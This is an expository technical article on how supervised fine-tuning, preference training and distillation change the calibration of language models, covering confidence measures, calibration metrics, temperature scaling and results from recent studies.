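# How supervised instruction tuning and distillation change the calibration of language models

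## Background: training on example answers and measuring confidence

A language model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. Of a hundred answers that a calibrated model gives with a confidence of 0.8, about eighty are correct. Meteorologists judged forecasters by this standard long before machine learning took it over. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, wrote the condition for neural networks as

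$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \in [0,1],$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the model's answer, $Y$ the right answer and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. A model whose confidence runs above its accuracy is overconfident; one whose confidence runs below it is underconfident.

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, which is a different property from accuracy and a weaker one than it sounds. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the example of a model that always reports 0.7 and is right 70 percent of the time. This model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong. Calibration still matters because users and automated systems rely on a model's confidence to decide whether to act on an answer or check it. Nearly every model in public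 use has had further training on example answers, which can improve or worsen its calibration.

### From base model to assistant

Language models first learn, in pretraining, to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues text well, but it may follow a question with either an answer or more questions in the same style, since both are common on the web.

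Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the base model to answer prompts. Developers pair each prompt with an example answer, called a demonstration, and train the model to reproduce it token by token. SFT is usually called instruction tuning when the demonstrations cover a broad mix of instructions. Most developers then add preference optimization, which trains the model on judgments of which of two answers is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a reward model that predicts these judgments. Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the probabilities of the better and worse answers without a reward model. Many developers finish with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each attempt, such as by checking the final number in a maths problem, and rewards the correct ones.

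*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents one such sequence in full. Its 7-billion-parameter model was pretrained on 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained on another 100 billion in "midtraining", a shorter stage on selected data. For the version that reasons step by step, the SFT stage made two passes over about 2.27 million examples. Two other language models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, generated most of these demonstrations, and people wrote few of them. For some of the coding and instruction-following prompts, the developers kept only answers that passed an automatic check. DPO and RLVR followed. A single SFT stage can therefore combine instruction tuning, copying from a stronger model and filtering for correctness.

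The SFT loss itself is short. For a prompt $x$ and a demonstration $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, gives to the demonstration's next token after the prompt and all the earlier tokens of the demonstration. A token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with probability 0.99 adds 0.01. The sum runs over the answer only. As Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, set out, the instruction serves as context and contributes no terms, and each position in the answer is in effect a classification problem with the whole vocabulary as its classes.

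The formula has no term for whether the demonstration is true, whether the model could have produced it unaided, or how confident the model is in the answer as a whole. Under some conditions this loss (cross-entropy) does calibrate a model, but it can affect confidence in complete answers only indirectly, through the probabilities of single tokens.

### Where the example answers come from

When another model supplies the training signal, the process is distillation: a student model learns from a teacher. In the simplest form the teacher writes answers and the student goes through ordinary SFT on the text. A richer form hands over the teacher's probabilities. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, write the loss at a given point $c$ in the text as

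$$\ell(c) = -\sum_{a \in V} q(a \mid c)\,\log \pi_\theta(a \mid c),$$

where $q$ is the teacher's distribution over the vocabulary $V$. Minimizing it is the same as minimizing the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the student's distribution lies from the teacher's.

The two forms are closely related. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) derives the SFT loss from the divergence by replacing the full teacher distribution with tokens sampled from it. Averaged over many samples, the two losses are the same up to a constant. With one sample per prompt, however, the student gets much less information about the teacher's distribution. If the teacher splits its probability 60 to 40 between two continuations, a single written answer shows only one of them, while the full distribution gives the probability of each.

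Both forms train the student on text it did not write, but in use the student continues from its own text, including its mistakes. On-policy distillation addresses this mismatch by having the student write the text and the teacher supply target probabilities at each token. Self-training uses no separate teacher and fine-tunes a model on its own answers. It is called rejection-sampling fine-tuning when the training set includes only sampled answers that pass a filter, usually a correctness check.

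### Why the supervised stage needs isolating

A model with "instruct" in its name has usually been through several of these stages, and comparing it with its base model measures their combined effect. For many models, no finer comparison is possible. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that closed models don't even offer a base model for comparison. Qwen3, a widely used open family, has no public checkpoint from just after SFT, according to *Stick to What You Know* (2026). Some models also don't go through the stages in a single pass. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 went through SFT, reinforcement learning, a second SFT on the best outputs of the resulting model, and then reinforcement learning again. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training twelve specialist models by SFT and reinforcement learning, then merging them into one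 by on-policy distillation.

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tracked high-confidence errors in an open model, the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, across its four published checkpoints (base, SFT, DPO and RLVR). These errors were 13.7 times as common at the end as at the start. There were 621 after DPO and 852 after RLVR, so RLVR alone accounted for more than a quarter of the total increase. Anyone who compared only the base and final models, and attributed the whole difference to instruction tuning, would wrongly include the increase from RLVR and whatever DPO added.

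Experiments that hold the data fixed also show that training methods affect confidence differently. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the same data by SFT, by DPO and by GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. SFT cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.163 to 0.034, while the other two made confidence less reliable. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, trained one model on the same set of maths problems by SFT, by reinforcement learning and by on-policy distillation. They sampled many solutions per problem and took a majority vote among only the most confident tenth. Compared with a vote among all the solutions, this raised the reinforcement learning model's average accuracy from 57.4 to 62.8 percent but lowered the SFT model's from 59.8 to 54.4 percent.

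Both experiments are limited, though, because they started from models that had already been through post-training. Xie and colleagues repaired a model whose last stage had been reinforcement learning, so the improvement they measured provides little evidence about what SFT does to a fresh base model.

The best remedy so far is the open model families Tülu 3, Olmo 2 and Olmo 3, which include a checkpoint for each training stage. Even these checkpoints need to be compared with care. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the SFT checkpoint of Olmo 3 Instruct starts from the SFT checkpoint of the reasoning version, not from the base model, and the base model itself saw instruction data and reasoning traces in midtraining. A cleaner design is to run SFT oneself on a base model and measure calibration before and after. *On the Calibration of Large Language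 Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) did this early on with LLaMA-7B, treating instruction tuning and RLHF as separate stages, and attributed the harm to calibration to instruction tuning.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed developers' public reports on nine recent model families, including Olmo 3, and found no calibration figures in any of them.

### Three readings of confidence

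"The model's confidence" can mean several measurable things. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) sorts the methods for measuring it into three families, which correspond to option confidence, sampling confidence and stated confidence.

Option confidence is the probability a model gives its chosen option in a multiple-choice question. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026) uses a typical method. It puts an answer cue after the question and reads the log-probability of each option letter. It then subtracts that letter's average over the whole test, because models tend to give some letters higher probability whatever the question, and rescales the results so that the option probabilities sum to one. Questions without options need another measure, such as the average probability of the answer's tokens, or the probability of "Yes" when the prompt asks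 the model whether its answer is correct.

Stated confidence is the number or words a model writes when prompted for its confidence. Sampling confidence is the share of repeated samples that give the same answer, so if 14 of 20 samples agree, it is 0.7.

These readings can differ widely for the same answers. In the models that *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) audited, stated confidence averaged 25 to 60 percentage points above confidence from token probabilities, and 60 to 78 points above accuracy. Token probability also depends on the text that precedes the answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) varied only that text, keeping each answer, its stated confidence and whether it was marked correct the same. Across five models and four datasets, the mean token probability was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that originally produced the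 answer. The answers looked underconfident in most settings when measured after the bare question, and overconfident in all settings when measured after the original prompt. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, the change of text reversed whether stated or token confidence was better calibrated.

SFT can also make different measures of confidence disagree. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) compared confidence scores before and after fine-tuning and found that scores based on probabilities tended towards overconfidence relative to the quality of the output, while scores based on consistency tended towards underconfidence. It measured consistency by how much the output varied when parts of the network were switched off at random, which is related to sampling confidence but not quite the same. Any claim that SFT improves or damages calibration therefore needs to specify the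 measure of confidence used.

### Scoring confidence against correctness

All the usual metrics use a confidence $p_i$ for each answer and a mark $y_i$, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The simplest is the overconfidence gap, which is mean confidence minus accuracy. Overconfidence on some answers can cancel underconfidence on others, so a model with a gap of zero can still be substantially miscalibrated.

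Expected calibration error (ECE) prevents most of that cancelling. It sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, commonly ten bins of equal width, and averages the distance between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin $B_m$:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|.$$

ECE is never smaller than the size of the overconfidence gap, and the two are equal when the model is overconfident in every bin or underconfident in every bin. But ECE depends on the choice of bins, and a model that always reports its overall accuracy as its confidence gets a perfect score of zero.

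The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and mark:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2.$$

The Brier score is a proper loss, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the predicted probabilities are the true ones. It rewards calibration, and it also rewards confidence that separates likely successes from likely failures. Some papers, including *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), sum the squared errors over all the options instead. This gives a scale from 0 to 2, so Brier scores from different papers are not always comparable.

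AUROC measures discrimination, which is how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones, regardless of the overall level of confidence. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Perfect ranking scores 1 and chance scores 0.5. Scores can also fall below 0.5. In Li and colleagues' comparison, the model trained with reinforcement learning averaged 0.320 when its confidence, read before any reasoning began, was used to distinguish problems it would solve from those it would not.

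Temperature is a setting and not a metric, but the distinction between level and discrimination depends on it. A model produces raw scores, or logits, $z_j$ for its options, and the probabilities follow from

$$p_j = \frac{\exp(z_j/T)}{\sum_k \exp(z_k/T)}.$$

Raising the temperature $T$ above 1 flattens the probabilities, while lowering it below 1 moves probability towards the options the model already favours. Guo and colleagues proposed temperature scaling, which involves choosing one $T$ on held-out answers and applying it to all later answers. Changing the temperature doesn't change which option is most probable, so accuracy stays the same.

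### Ten answers, worked through

Suppose a model answers ten questions with two options each and gets seven right.

| Answers | Correct | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

At $T = 1$, the mean confidence is $(4 \times 0.90 + 6 \times 0.80)/10 = 0.84$ and the accuracy is 0.70, so the overconfidence gap is 0.14. The two groups fall into different bins. Confidence exceeds accuracy by $0.90 - 0.75 = 0.15$ in the upper bin and by $0.80 - 0.67 = 0.13$ in the lower bin, so the ECE is $0.4 \times 0.15 + 0.6 \times 0.13 = 0.14$. The ECE equals the overconfidence gap because confidence exceeds accuracy in both bins.

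Setting the temperature to 2 takes the square root of the odds when there are two options, so 9 to 1 becomes 3 to 1, and 4 to 1 becomes 2 to 1. Mean confidence drops to 0.70, and the overconfidence gap and the ECE are both zero.

Changing the temperature has not changed how the answers rank by confidence, so the AUROC is the same at both temperatures. The seven correct and three wrong answers form 21 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 6 pairs, the wrong answer has it in 4, and 11 are ties, which count as half, so the AUROC is $(6 + 5.5)/21 = 0.55$. The Brier score improves from 0.228 to 0.208, but a constant confidence of 0.70 would score 0.210. The confidences are now perfectly calibrated, but they are nearly useless for deciding which answers to check.

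Suppose one of the errors moves from the lower group to the upper, so that 5 of 6 answers are correct in the lower group and 2 of 4 in the upper. Accuracy, mean confidence and the gap are unchanged, and $T = 2$ still brings the gap to zero. But this scaling now raises the ECE from 0.18 to 0.20 and leaves the AUROC at 0.31. The model is more confident in the group where it is more often wrong, and no temperature can reverse that order.

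With three or more options, changing the temperature can change which of two inputs has the higher confidence. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) gives an example with logits $(-2, -3, -3)$ for one input and $(0, -0.1, -3)$ for another. At $T = 1$ the first has the higher confidence, 0.576 against 0.512. At $T = 3$ the second does, 0.428 against 0.411. The first input has two options moderately below the top one, while the second has one very close to the top and one far below, so raising the temperature flattens the two distributions by different amounts. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives a four-option example in which three inputs are ranked differently at each of three temperatures. But these changes in order depend on how the remaining probability is spread among the other options, and since nothing ties that spread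 to which answers are right, any resulting improvement in ranking would be mostly luck.

A real model's miscalibration can be far more one-sided than that of the ten answers above. Sumit and colleagues tested Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on 600 multiple-choice questions. It got 57.3 percent right with a mean confidence of 0.963, a gap of 0.390. Its ECE was 0.391, so nearly all of its miscalibration was overconfidence. Rescaling with a temperature of about 10.5, fitted on half of the questions, reduced the ECE on the other half to 0.074. The AUROC before rescaling was 0.711, which is better than chance but far from reliable.

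They also kept the exact log-probabilities so that rounding would not distort the ranking by confidence. The model's confidence was at least 0.999999 on 283 of the 600 questions, so probabilities stored at limited precision would have tied. Any method that merely made the model less confident would then have broken the ties and seemed to improve its discrimination.

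## Fitting labelled answers: when cross-entropy calibrates a model and when it overshoots

Given enough fresh examples, minimizing cross-entropy brings a model's probabilities into line with the frequencies in its training data. Cross-entropy alone therefore does not explain a model like Qwen3-1.7B, which got 57 percent of its questions right with a mean confidence of 0.96. The overconfidence may come from training on rewards or preferences, or from making several passes over the same labels during SFT.

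### Why the loss settles on the true frequency

Take a type of question with two possible answers, A and B. A is the right answer to 70 percent of such questions, and the model has no means of telling which ones. If it gives A the probability $p$ every time, its average loss per question is

$$L(p) = -0.7\log p - 0.3\log(1-p).$$

The expected cross-entropy is 0.693 at $p = 0.5$, 0.611 at 0.7, 0.765 at 0.9 and 1.389 at 0.99. Its derivative is zero where $0.7/p = 0.3/(1-p)$, which is true only at $p = 0.7$. The model then answers A with a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70 percent of the time.

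Nothing here depends on the number 0.7 or on there being only two answers. For any true distribution of answers $P$, the average cross-entropy splits into two parts,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}\bigl[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\bigr] = H(P) + D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, \pi_\theta).$$

The entropy $H(P)$ measures how unpredictable the answers are, and training cannot change it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero only when the model's probabilities equal the true ones, which makes cross-entropy a proper loss. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie and colleagues start from the same identity to argue that pretraining and SFT both promote calibration.

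The pull towards 0.7 is also visible in single training steps. The derivative of the loss with respect to the logit of A is $p - 1$ for an example labelled A and $p$ for one labelled B. Suppose $p$ has risen to 0.9 and the model trains on ten typical examples, seven labelled A and three labelled B. Each A example pushes the logit up by 0.1 and each B example pushes it down by 0.9. The totals are 0.7 up and 2.7 down, so the logit falls. At $p = 0.7$ both totals are 2.1, and the logit does not change.

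If a model instead receives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, answering A with probability $p$ gives an average reward of $0.3 + 0.4p$. This is highest at $p = 1$, so the best policy is to answer A every time, and the model's probabilities then don't reflect the 30 percent of cases in which A is wrong.

### What the argument assumes

The calculation uses the true frequency, but a training set contains only a sample. The share labelled A will typically miss 0.7 by about 0.14 with ten examples and by about 0.02 with 500. A model that fits its data perfectly can therefore give a badly wrong probability for a rare type of question.

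The test questions must also resemble the training ones. If A is right only half the time in the setting where people use the model, a confidence of 0.7 is 20 points too high, and further training on the old data won't reveal the error. Wrong labels cause a similar problem. Cross-entropy fits the model's confidence in A to how often annotators or another model wrote A, even if they did so because of a shared misconception.

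Finally, the model must be flexible enough to correct its confidence at each level where confidence and accuracy differ. It can do this without representing the true distribution for each question. For example, a model might be unable to distinguish two equally common types of question, one where A is right 90 percent of the time and one where A is right 50 percent of the time. Its best probability for A is 0.7 on both types, and A is right for 70 percent of the questions overall. The model is therefore calibrated, although its discrimination is poor.

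### Repeated passes over the same labels

Properness concerns the average loss over unlimited new questions, but an SFT dataset is finite and usually gives each question a single answer. Suppose the dataset contains ten questions of the type above, seven labelled A and three labelled B. On the first pass, the model cannot tell them apart, so the best it can do is give A a probability of 0.7 on each. By the fifth pass, it may have learned to identify each question and its label from incidental features, such as a name or a turn of phrase. It can then give each question's label a probability near 1, and the training loss drops from 0.611 towards zero.

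One-hot labels put probability 1 on one answer and 0 on the rest, but a softmax only approaches 1, so the model never matches them exactly. With two answers, a probability of 0.9 requires a gap of 2.2 between the logits, 0.99 requires 4.6 and 0.999 requires 6.9. Widening the gaps always lowers the training loss a little further, so training keeps pushing the logits apart after the model has every training answer right.

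The same parameters produce the logits for new questions, where wide gaps between logits can make the model overconfident. Suppose the model still answers A to every new question of this type, but now with a confidence of 0.95. Its accuracy stays at 70 percent, but its overconfidence gap grows from zero to 0.25 and its average loss on new questions rises from 0.61 to 0.93. A developer who tracks only training loss and test accuracy will not notice the overconfidence.

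Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, observed this pattern across different models. Early checkpoints were better calibrated, while later training or fine-tuning added little accuracy but much calibration error. They attribute this to the model gradually losing information about uncertainty in both its internal features and its predictions. To counter this, they use the early model as an anchor during the rest of training, and they report better calibration than existing methods on image classification and multiple-choice questions.

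Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, use the point at which training stops to explain why image classifiers are sometimes badly overconfident while the pretrained language models they tested were not. Developers of language models watch the loss on held-out text closely and stop before it rises, whereas developers of classifiers care about the error rate and often keep training while the test loss climbs. Fine-tuning a language model for several passes on a few hundred or a few thousand labelled answers, using a task score to decide when to stop, looks more like training a classifier.

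Repetition can make a model overconfident, and so can training on examples whose answers it already knew. Label smoothing and focal loss are attempts to limit this overconfidence by changing the training loss.

### From tokens to meanings

So far each answer has been a single token. Longer answers can express the same meaning in different strings, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", and these strings have different probabilities. People care whether the meaning is right, but the SFT loss scores only tokens. It isn't obvious why this loss should calibrate a model's confidence in the meaning of its answer, but Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation.

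Their measure is a form of sampling confidence. They sample 50 answers to a question at temperature 1 and group them by meaning. The largest group is the model's answer, and its share of the samples is the model's confidence.

Now suppose that a model is miscalibrated over meanings, so that only 60 percent of its answers are right among questions with a confidence of 0.7. A simple adjustment lowers the loss: on each of these questions, the probability of every string in the largest group is multiplied by 9/14, and all the probabilities are then rescaled to sum to one. The group's total goes from 0.7 to 0.6, and the relative probabilities of the phrasings within it stay the same. The loss rises by 0.154 when the reference answer belongs to the group, which happens 60 percent of the time, and falls by 0.288 in the other 40 percent. On average, it falls by 0.023 per question.

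Their main theorem makes this exact. For a confidence $c$ in the most likely meaning, they consider all adjustments of the form

$$\tilde{\pi}(z \mid x) \propto \pi_\theta(z \mid x)\,\exp\bigl(\tau(c)\,\mathbb{1}[z \text{ has the most likely meaning}]\bigr),$$

where $\tau$ can be any function of the confidence with values between $-1$ and $1$. A model is perfectly calibrated over meanings if and only if no such adjustment lowers its expected loss. The proof turns on the slope of the loss. For a small adjustment at confidence $c$, the slope is proportional to $c$ minus the accuracy at $c$, so any mismatch means that a small step in one direction helps. And because the loss is convex in the adjustment, a slope of zero means that no larger step helps either.

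The theorem holds for every model and every way of grouping answers, but it does not establish whether training finds these improvements. That part of the argument is a conjecture with partial support. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy for the model to learn, and they examine when this kind of adjustment is easy. A language model writes one token at a time, so making "Paris" less likely overall requires changing token probabilities along every phrasing that might lead there. To do that, the model needs a running estimate, starting before it writes anything, of how likely its answer is to mean "Paris". They prove that a small additional circuit can make the adjustment if this estimate is available. The estimate concerns only which answer the model will give, not whether that answer is right.

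This argument lets us predict when a model will be calibrated without using labelled answers. Models trained with cross-entropy (in pretraining or SFT) should be calibrated on questions like those in their training data, provided they can predict the distribution of their own answers from the question alone. The argument gives no reason to expect calibration after RLHF, DPO or RLVR, though it doesn't rule it out. It also gives no reason to expect calibration on chain-of-thought answers, because the model often can't predict its conclusion before reasoning at length.

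Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 evaluations, on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. They used two sets of maths problems and two of factual questions, all with open-ended answers. Each prompt included five worked examples showing whether to reply with a word or phrase, a full sentence, or a chain of thought.

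Base models that answered directly were well calibrated in nearly every evaluation, whether they replied in a word or a sentence. Calibration did not visibly depend on model size or accuracy, and even models below a billion parameters were well calibrated. Earlier work on multiple-choice questions, by contrast, found that larger base models were better calibrated.

Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, and most of those were overconfident. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of SFT, but the Mistral-7B models do, because one public version has only supervised instruction tuning and another adds DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT versions were both better calibrated. That fits the theory, but it comes from a single model family and a single SFT dataset. The result also supports the theory less than it appears to, because the theory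 covers SFT only for test questions that resemble the SFT data. A general instruction dataset may contain little that resembles competition maths, so the model more plausibly kept its good calibration there from pretraining than gained it from SFT.

Even base models were poorly calibrated when they answered maths problems with chain of thought, and they were unexpectedly underconfident. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the most common final answer was almost always right but often appeared in only a modest share of the samples. If 30 of 50 solutions to every problem reach the right number and the rest give various wrong ones, accuracy is 100 percent but confidence is only 0.6. Post-trained models with chain of thought were also underconfident on GSM8K, but overconfident on the harder maths problems. The same base models were calibrated on the same problems when they had to answer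 immediately, so the maths itself did not cause the miscalibration.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested the proposed mechanism more directly with five sizes of Qwen2.5 base model and all three reply styles. For each combination, they trained a small add-on to output the model's own distribution of answers to GSM8K problems straight from the question. The original model was well calibrated where the add-on succeeded. Calibration error was high where the add-on did badly, which was in the chain-of-thought cases and on full-sentence replies from the smallest model. These results could easily have contradicted the mechanism and didn't, but fifteen cases on one dataset aren't enough to establish it.

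The argument is weakest where it requires test questions to resemble the training data. Nobody pretrains a model only on GSM8K, so the argument works only if a huge and varied training set makes a model behave as though it had been trained on each test set. Nakkiran and colleagues accept that this will sometimes fail, and would expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, where the answers people often write are wrong.

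### SFT as a repair for overconfident models

Two studies from Amazon found that SFT greatly improved calibration. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. One task was CommonsenseQA (CSQA), a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning, and the other was labelling prompts from an OpenAI moderation dataset as safe or unsafe. Each task had only 500 training examples. The SFT runs trained the model on the single token that states the decision, so the worked case with A and B describes them almost exactly. The GRPO runs rewarded correct decisions and let the model reason first. The study also tested the models on questions from outside the training data, using OpenBookQA and XSTest.

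The table gives averages over the three model sizes, with accuracy in percent and ECE in percentage points.

| Dataset | Accuracy: start / SFT / GRPO | ECE: start / SFT / GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| CSQA | 75.0 / 76.3 / 79.8 | 22.6 / 7.4 / 18.7 |
| OpenAI moderation | 79.4 / 86.5 / 88.5 | 19.3 / 4.2 / 11.3 |
| OpenBookQA (not trained on) | 86.3 / 86.9 / 91.1 | 12.3 / 4.6 / 7.7 |
| XSTest (not trained on) | 79.8 / 83.0 / 84.6 | 18.9 / 9.0 / 15.3 |

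SFT reduced ECE to about 7 points on CSQA and 4 on moderation, and most of the improvement carried over to the datasets not used in training. GRPO improved accuracy more, and its smaller reductions in ECE came from that gain. The starting models' mean confidence was close to 1 on all four datasets, and it stayed there after GRPO.

The models that Yaldiz and colleagues call "base" had already been post-trained. An appendix discusses them as instruction-tuned models, and the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how the developers post-trained the small models in the family, first by distillation on answers from larger teachers and then by on-policy distillation. Nakkiran and colleagues included the pretrained-only versions of the same three sizes in their tests of base models, nearly all of which were well calibrated when they answered directly. Because those tests used sampling confidence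 and different questions, the comparison only suggests that the overconfidence comes from post-training.

A model's initial calibration determines whether SFT raises or lowers its confidence. On CSQA, the 1.7-billion-parameter model began with an accuracy of 67 percent and a confidence of about 0.97. Among a hundred training examples, the 67 it gets right each push the logit of its chosen answer up by 0.03, for a total of 2. The 33 it gets wrong each push it down by 0.97, for a total of 32, so almost the whole effect of the first steps is to lower confidence. In a base model that is already calibrated, the upward and downward pushes balance from the start, and further passes can only preserve or worsen calibration.

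Some features of the experiment favour SFT. The runs made five passes over their 500 examples, enough to risk overshoot, but Yaldiz and colleagues reported the checkpoint that did best on the test set. The comparison with GRPO also changes the text that comes before the answer. An SFT model states its decision at once, while a GRPO model can write out its reasoning first, and confidence measured after reasoning is a different quantity from confidence measured without it. Yaldiz and colleagues also tested the models before fine-tuning, replacing the reasoning behind a decision with reasoning from another example that supported a different decision. The models switched decisions in 92 to 100 percent of cases and were again almost certain. The probability of the decision token reflected how clearly the reasoning pointed to an answer and carried little information about whether the answer was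 right. Part of the calibration gap between SFT and GRPO therefore probably comes from the reasoning rather than the training method.

The other Amazon study, *Know When You're Wrong*, compared SFT, GRPO and DPO on seven tests: four classification tasks, GSM8K, and two versions of TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, one with retrieved documents and one without. SFT lowered the ECE to 0.034 and raised the average AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879, so both calibration and discrimination improved. GRPO and DPO lowered the ECE a little, to 0.135 and 0.117, but again mainly through higher accuracy. The AUROC barely changed under GRPO, at 0.809, and fell to 0.785 under DPO.

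Breaking the results down by confidence shows more than the averages do. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, Xie and colleagues sorted the answers into ten equal groups by confidence. In the second-lowest group, the starting model was right 65 percent of the time with a confidence of 1.000. After SFT, the corresponding group was right 75 percent of the time with a confidence of 0.755. On TriviaQA without documents, the starting model's confidence was too extreme at both ends, and the lowest group had a confidence of 0.000 although 16.5 percent of its answers were right. SFT made both ends less extreme. On GSM8K it overcorrected slightly, leaving a confidence of about 0.96 in groups where every answer was right.

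These runs were unlikely to overfit because they used a low learning rate and made only about one and a half passes over the 35,000 training samples (1,600 steps of 32 examples each).

The source of the training answers mattered too. For GSM8K and TriviaQA, Xie and colleagues trained on the model's own correct answers. They sampled solutions to each maths problem and kept the first with the right final number, and did much the same for the factual questions. This raised GSM8K accuracy from 92.5 to 94.6 percent, but training on the written solutions that come with the dataset lowered it to 83.1 percent, apparently because they disrupted the way the model reasoned.

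The improved calibration should not be credited to these self-written answers, though, because the training data also included examples of the question used to measure confidence. For the open-ended tests, confidence was the probability of "Yes" when the prompt asked the model whether its answer was correct. Xie and colleagues mixed right and wrong answers from the model and trained it to label them, which makes confidence a classification problem with fresh, accurate labels, the setting in which cross-entropy works best. The result shows that SFT can teach a model to judge its answers, but provides no evidence that training on the answers alone would have the same effect.

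Xie and colleagues started with a heavily post-trained and overconfident model, which their settings name as Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. They say its training ended with reinforcement learning by GRPO, citing the *Qwen3 Technical Report*. But that report came out before this release and describes distillation for the original 4-billion-parameter model, so it does not confirm how the later model was trained.

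The repair was useful in practice. Xie and colleagues built a system that answers TriviaQA questions from memory and looks up documents only when its confidence is below a threshold. With the starting model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 only increased the share of questions with lookups from 25 to 31 percent, because few answers had a confidence in between. With the SFT model, the share rose from 2 to 84 percent, so an operator could use the threshold to control how often the system looked things up. At a threshold of 0.7, the system gained 95 percent of the possible improvement in accuracy while looking up documents for 58 percent of questions.

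### Epochs, sample size and seed

Short answers with a fixed set of options are the easiest case for cross-entropy. *Confident in a Confidence Score* examined longer outputs: translations from English into Afrikaans, answers to questions about a passage (SQuAD) and solutions to GSM8K problems. It tested twelve confidence scores on six models, from the small BART and Flan-T5 to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, for a total of 216 combinations of score, dataset and model. It averaged each figure over three random seeds.

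Translations can be partly right, so the study used the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) in place of ECE. To compute it, one discards outputs in order of confidence, lowest first, and tracks the average quality of those that remain. The area under this curve is then compared with the areas for a random order and for an ideal one:

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{conf}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{ideal}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}.$$

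A perfect ordering scores 1, a random one scores 0, and one worse than random scores below 0. *Confident in a Confidence Score* calls this metric a measure of calibration, but like AUROC, it measures discrimination.

After SFT, the PRR fell in 112 of the 216 combinations and rose in 104. The change was statistically significant in 43 of the declines and 47 of the rises. The direction looks random, and the study concludes that no one can predict which way SFT will move a confidence score.

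The even split is partly an artefact of how the study counts. Some of the twelve scores, such as the average log-probability of the tokens, rise with confidence, while others, such as the entropy of the token probabilities, fall with it. The study computes the PRR from the raw values of both kinds, so the same change appears twice with opposite signs. For BART on the translation task, the PRR rose by 0.209 with log-probability and fell by 0.208 with entropy. The study counts this as one improvement and one decline, although both scores had become more informative. With average log-probability alone, which has the right sign, the PRR rose in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset. Four of the five declines were on GSM8K.

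The comparison before and after SFT has a second difficulty. Without fine-tuning, some of the models continue the text instead of performing the task, so their confidence refers to something else. The study therefore also compared the model after one epoch (one full pass over the training data) with the final model. The PRR fell in 110 of 216 combinations, but only two of these declines were significant. The differences between seeds were often as large as the average change. For the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on translation, for example, the PRR with log-probability rose by 0.019 with a standard deviation of 0.159.

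Over ten epochs, the PRR still dropped by as much as 0.290 from one epoch to the next. With average log-probability as the score, the largest drop was 0.200, for the smaller Gemma 2 model on SQuAD. Which score worked best also changed during training, so one chosen after two epochs may no longer be best after ten.

The number of training examples had a smaller effect. With the number of epochs fixed, training on 100, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 examples led to significantly different PRRs in 31 of the 216 combinations. But more examples also meant more training steps. When every run had 2,500 steps, PRRs differed significantly in 13 combinations, so much of the apparent effect of sample size came from longer training.

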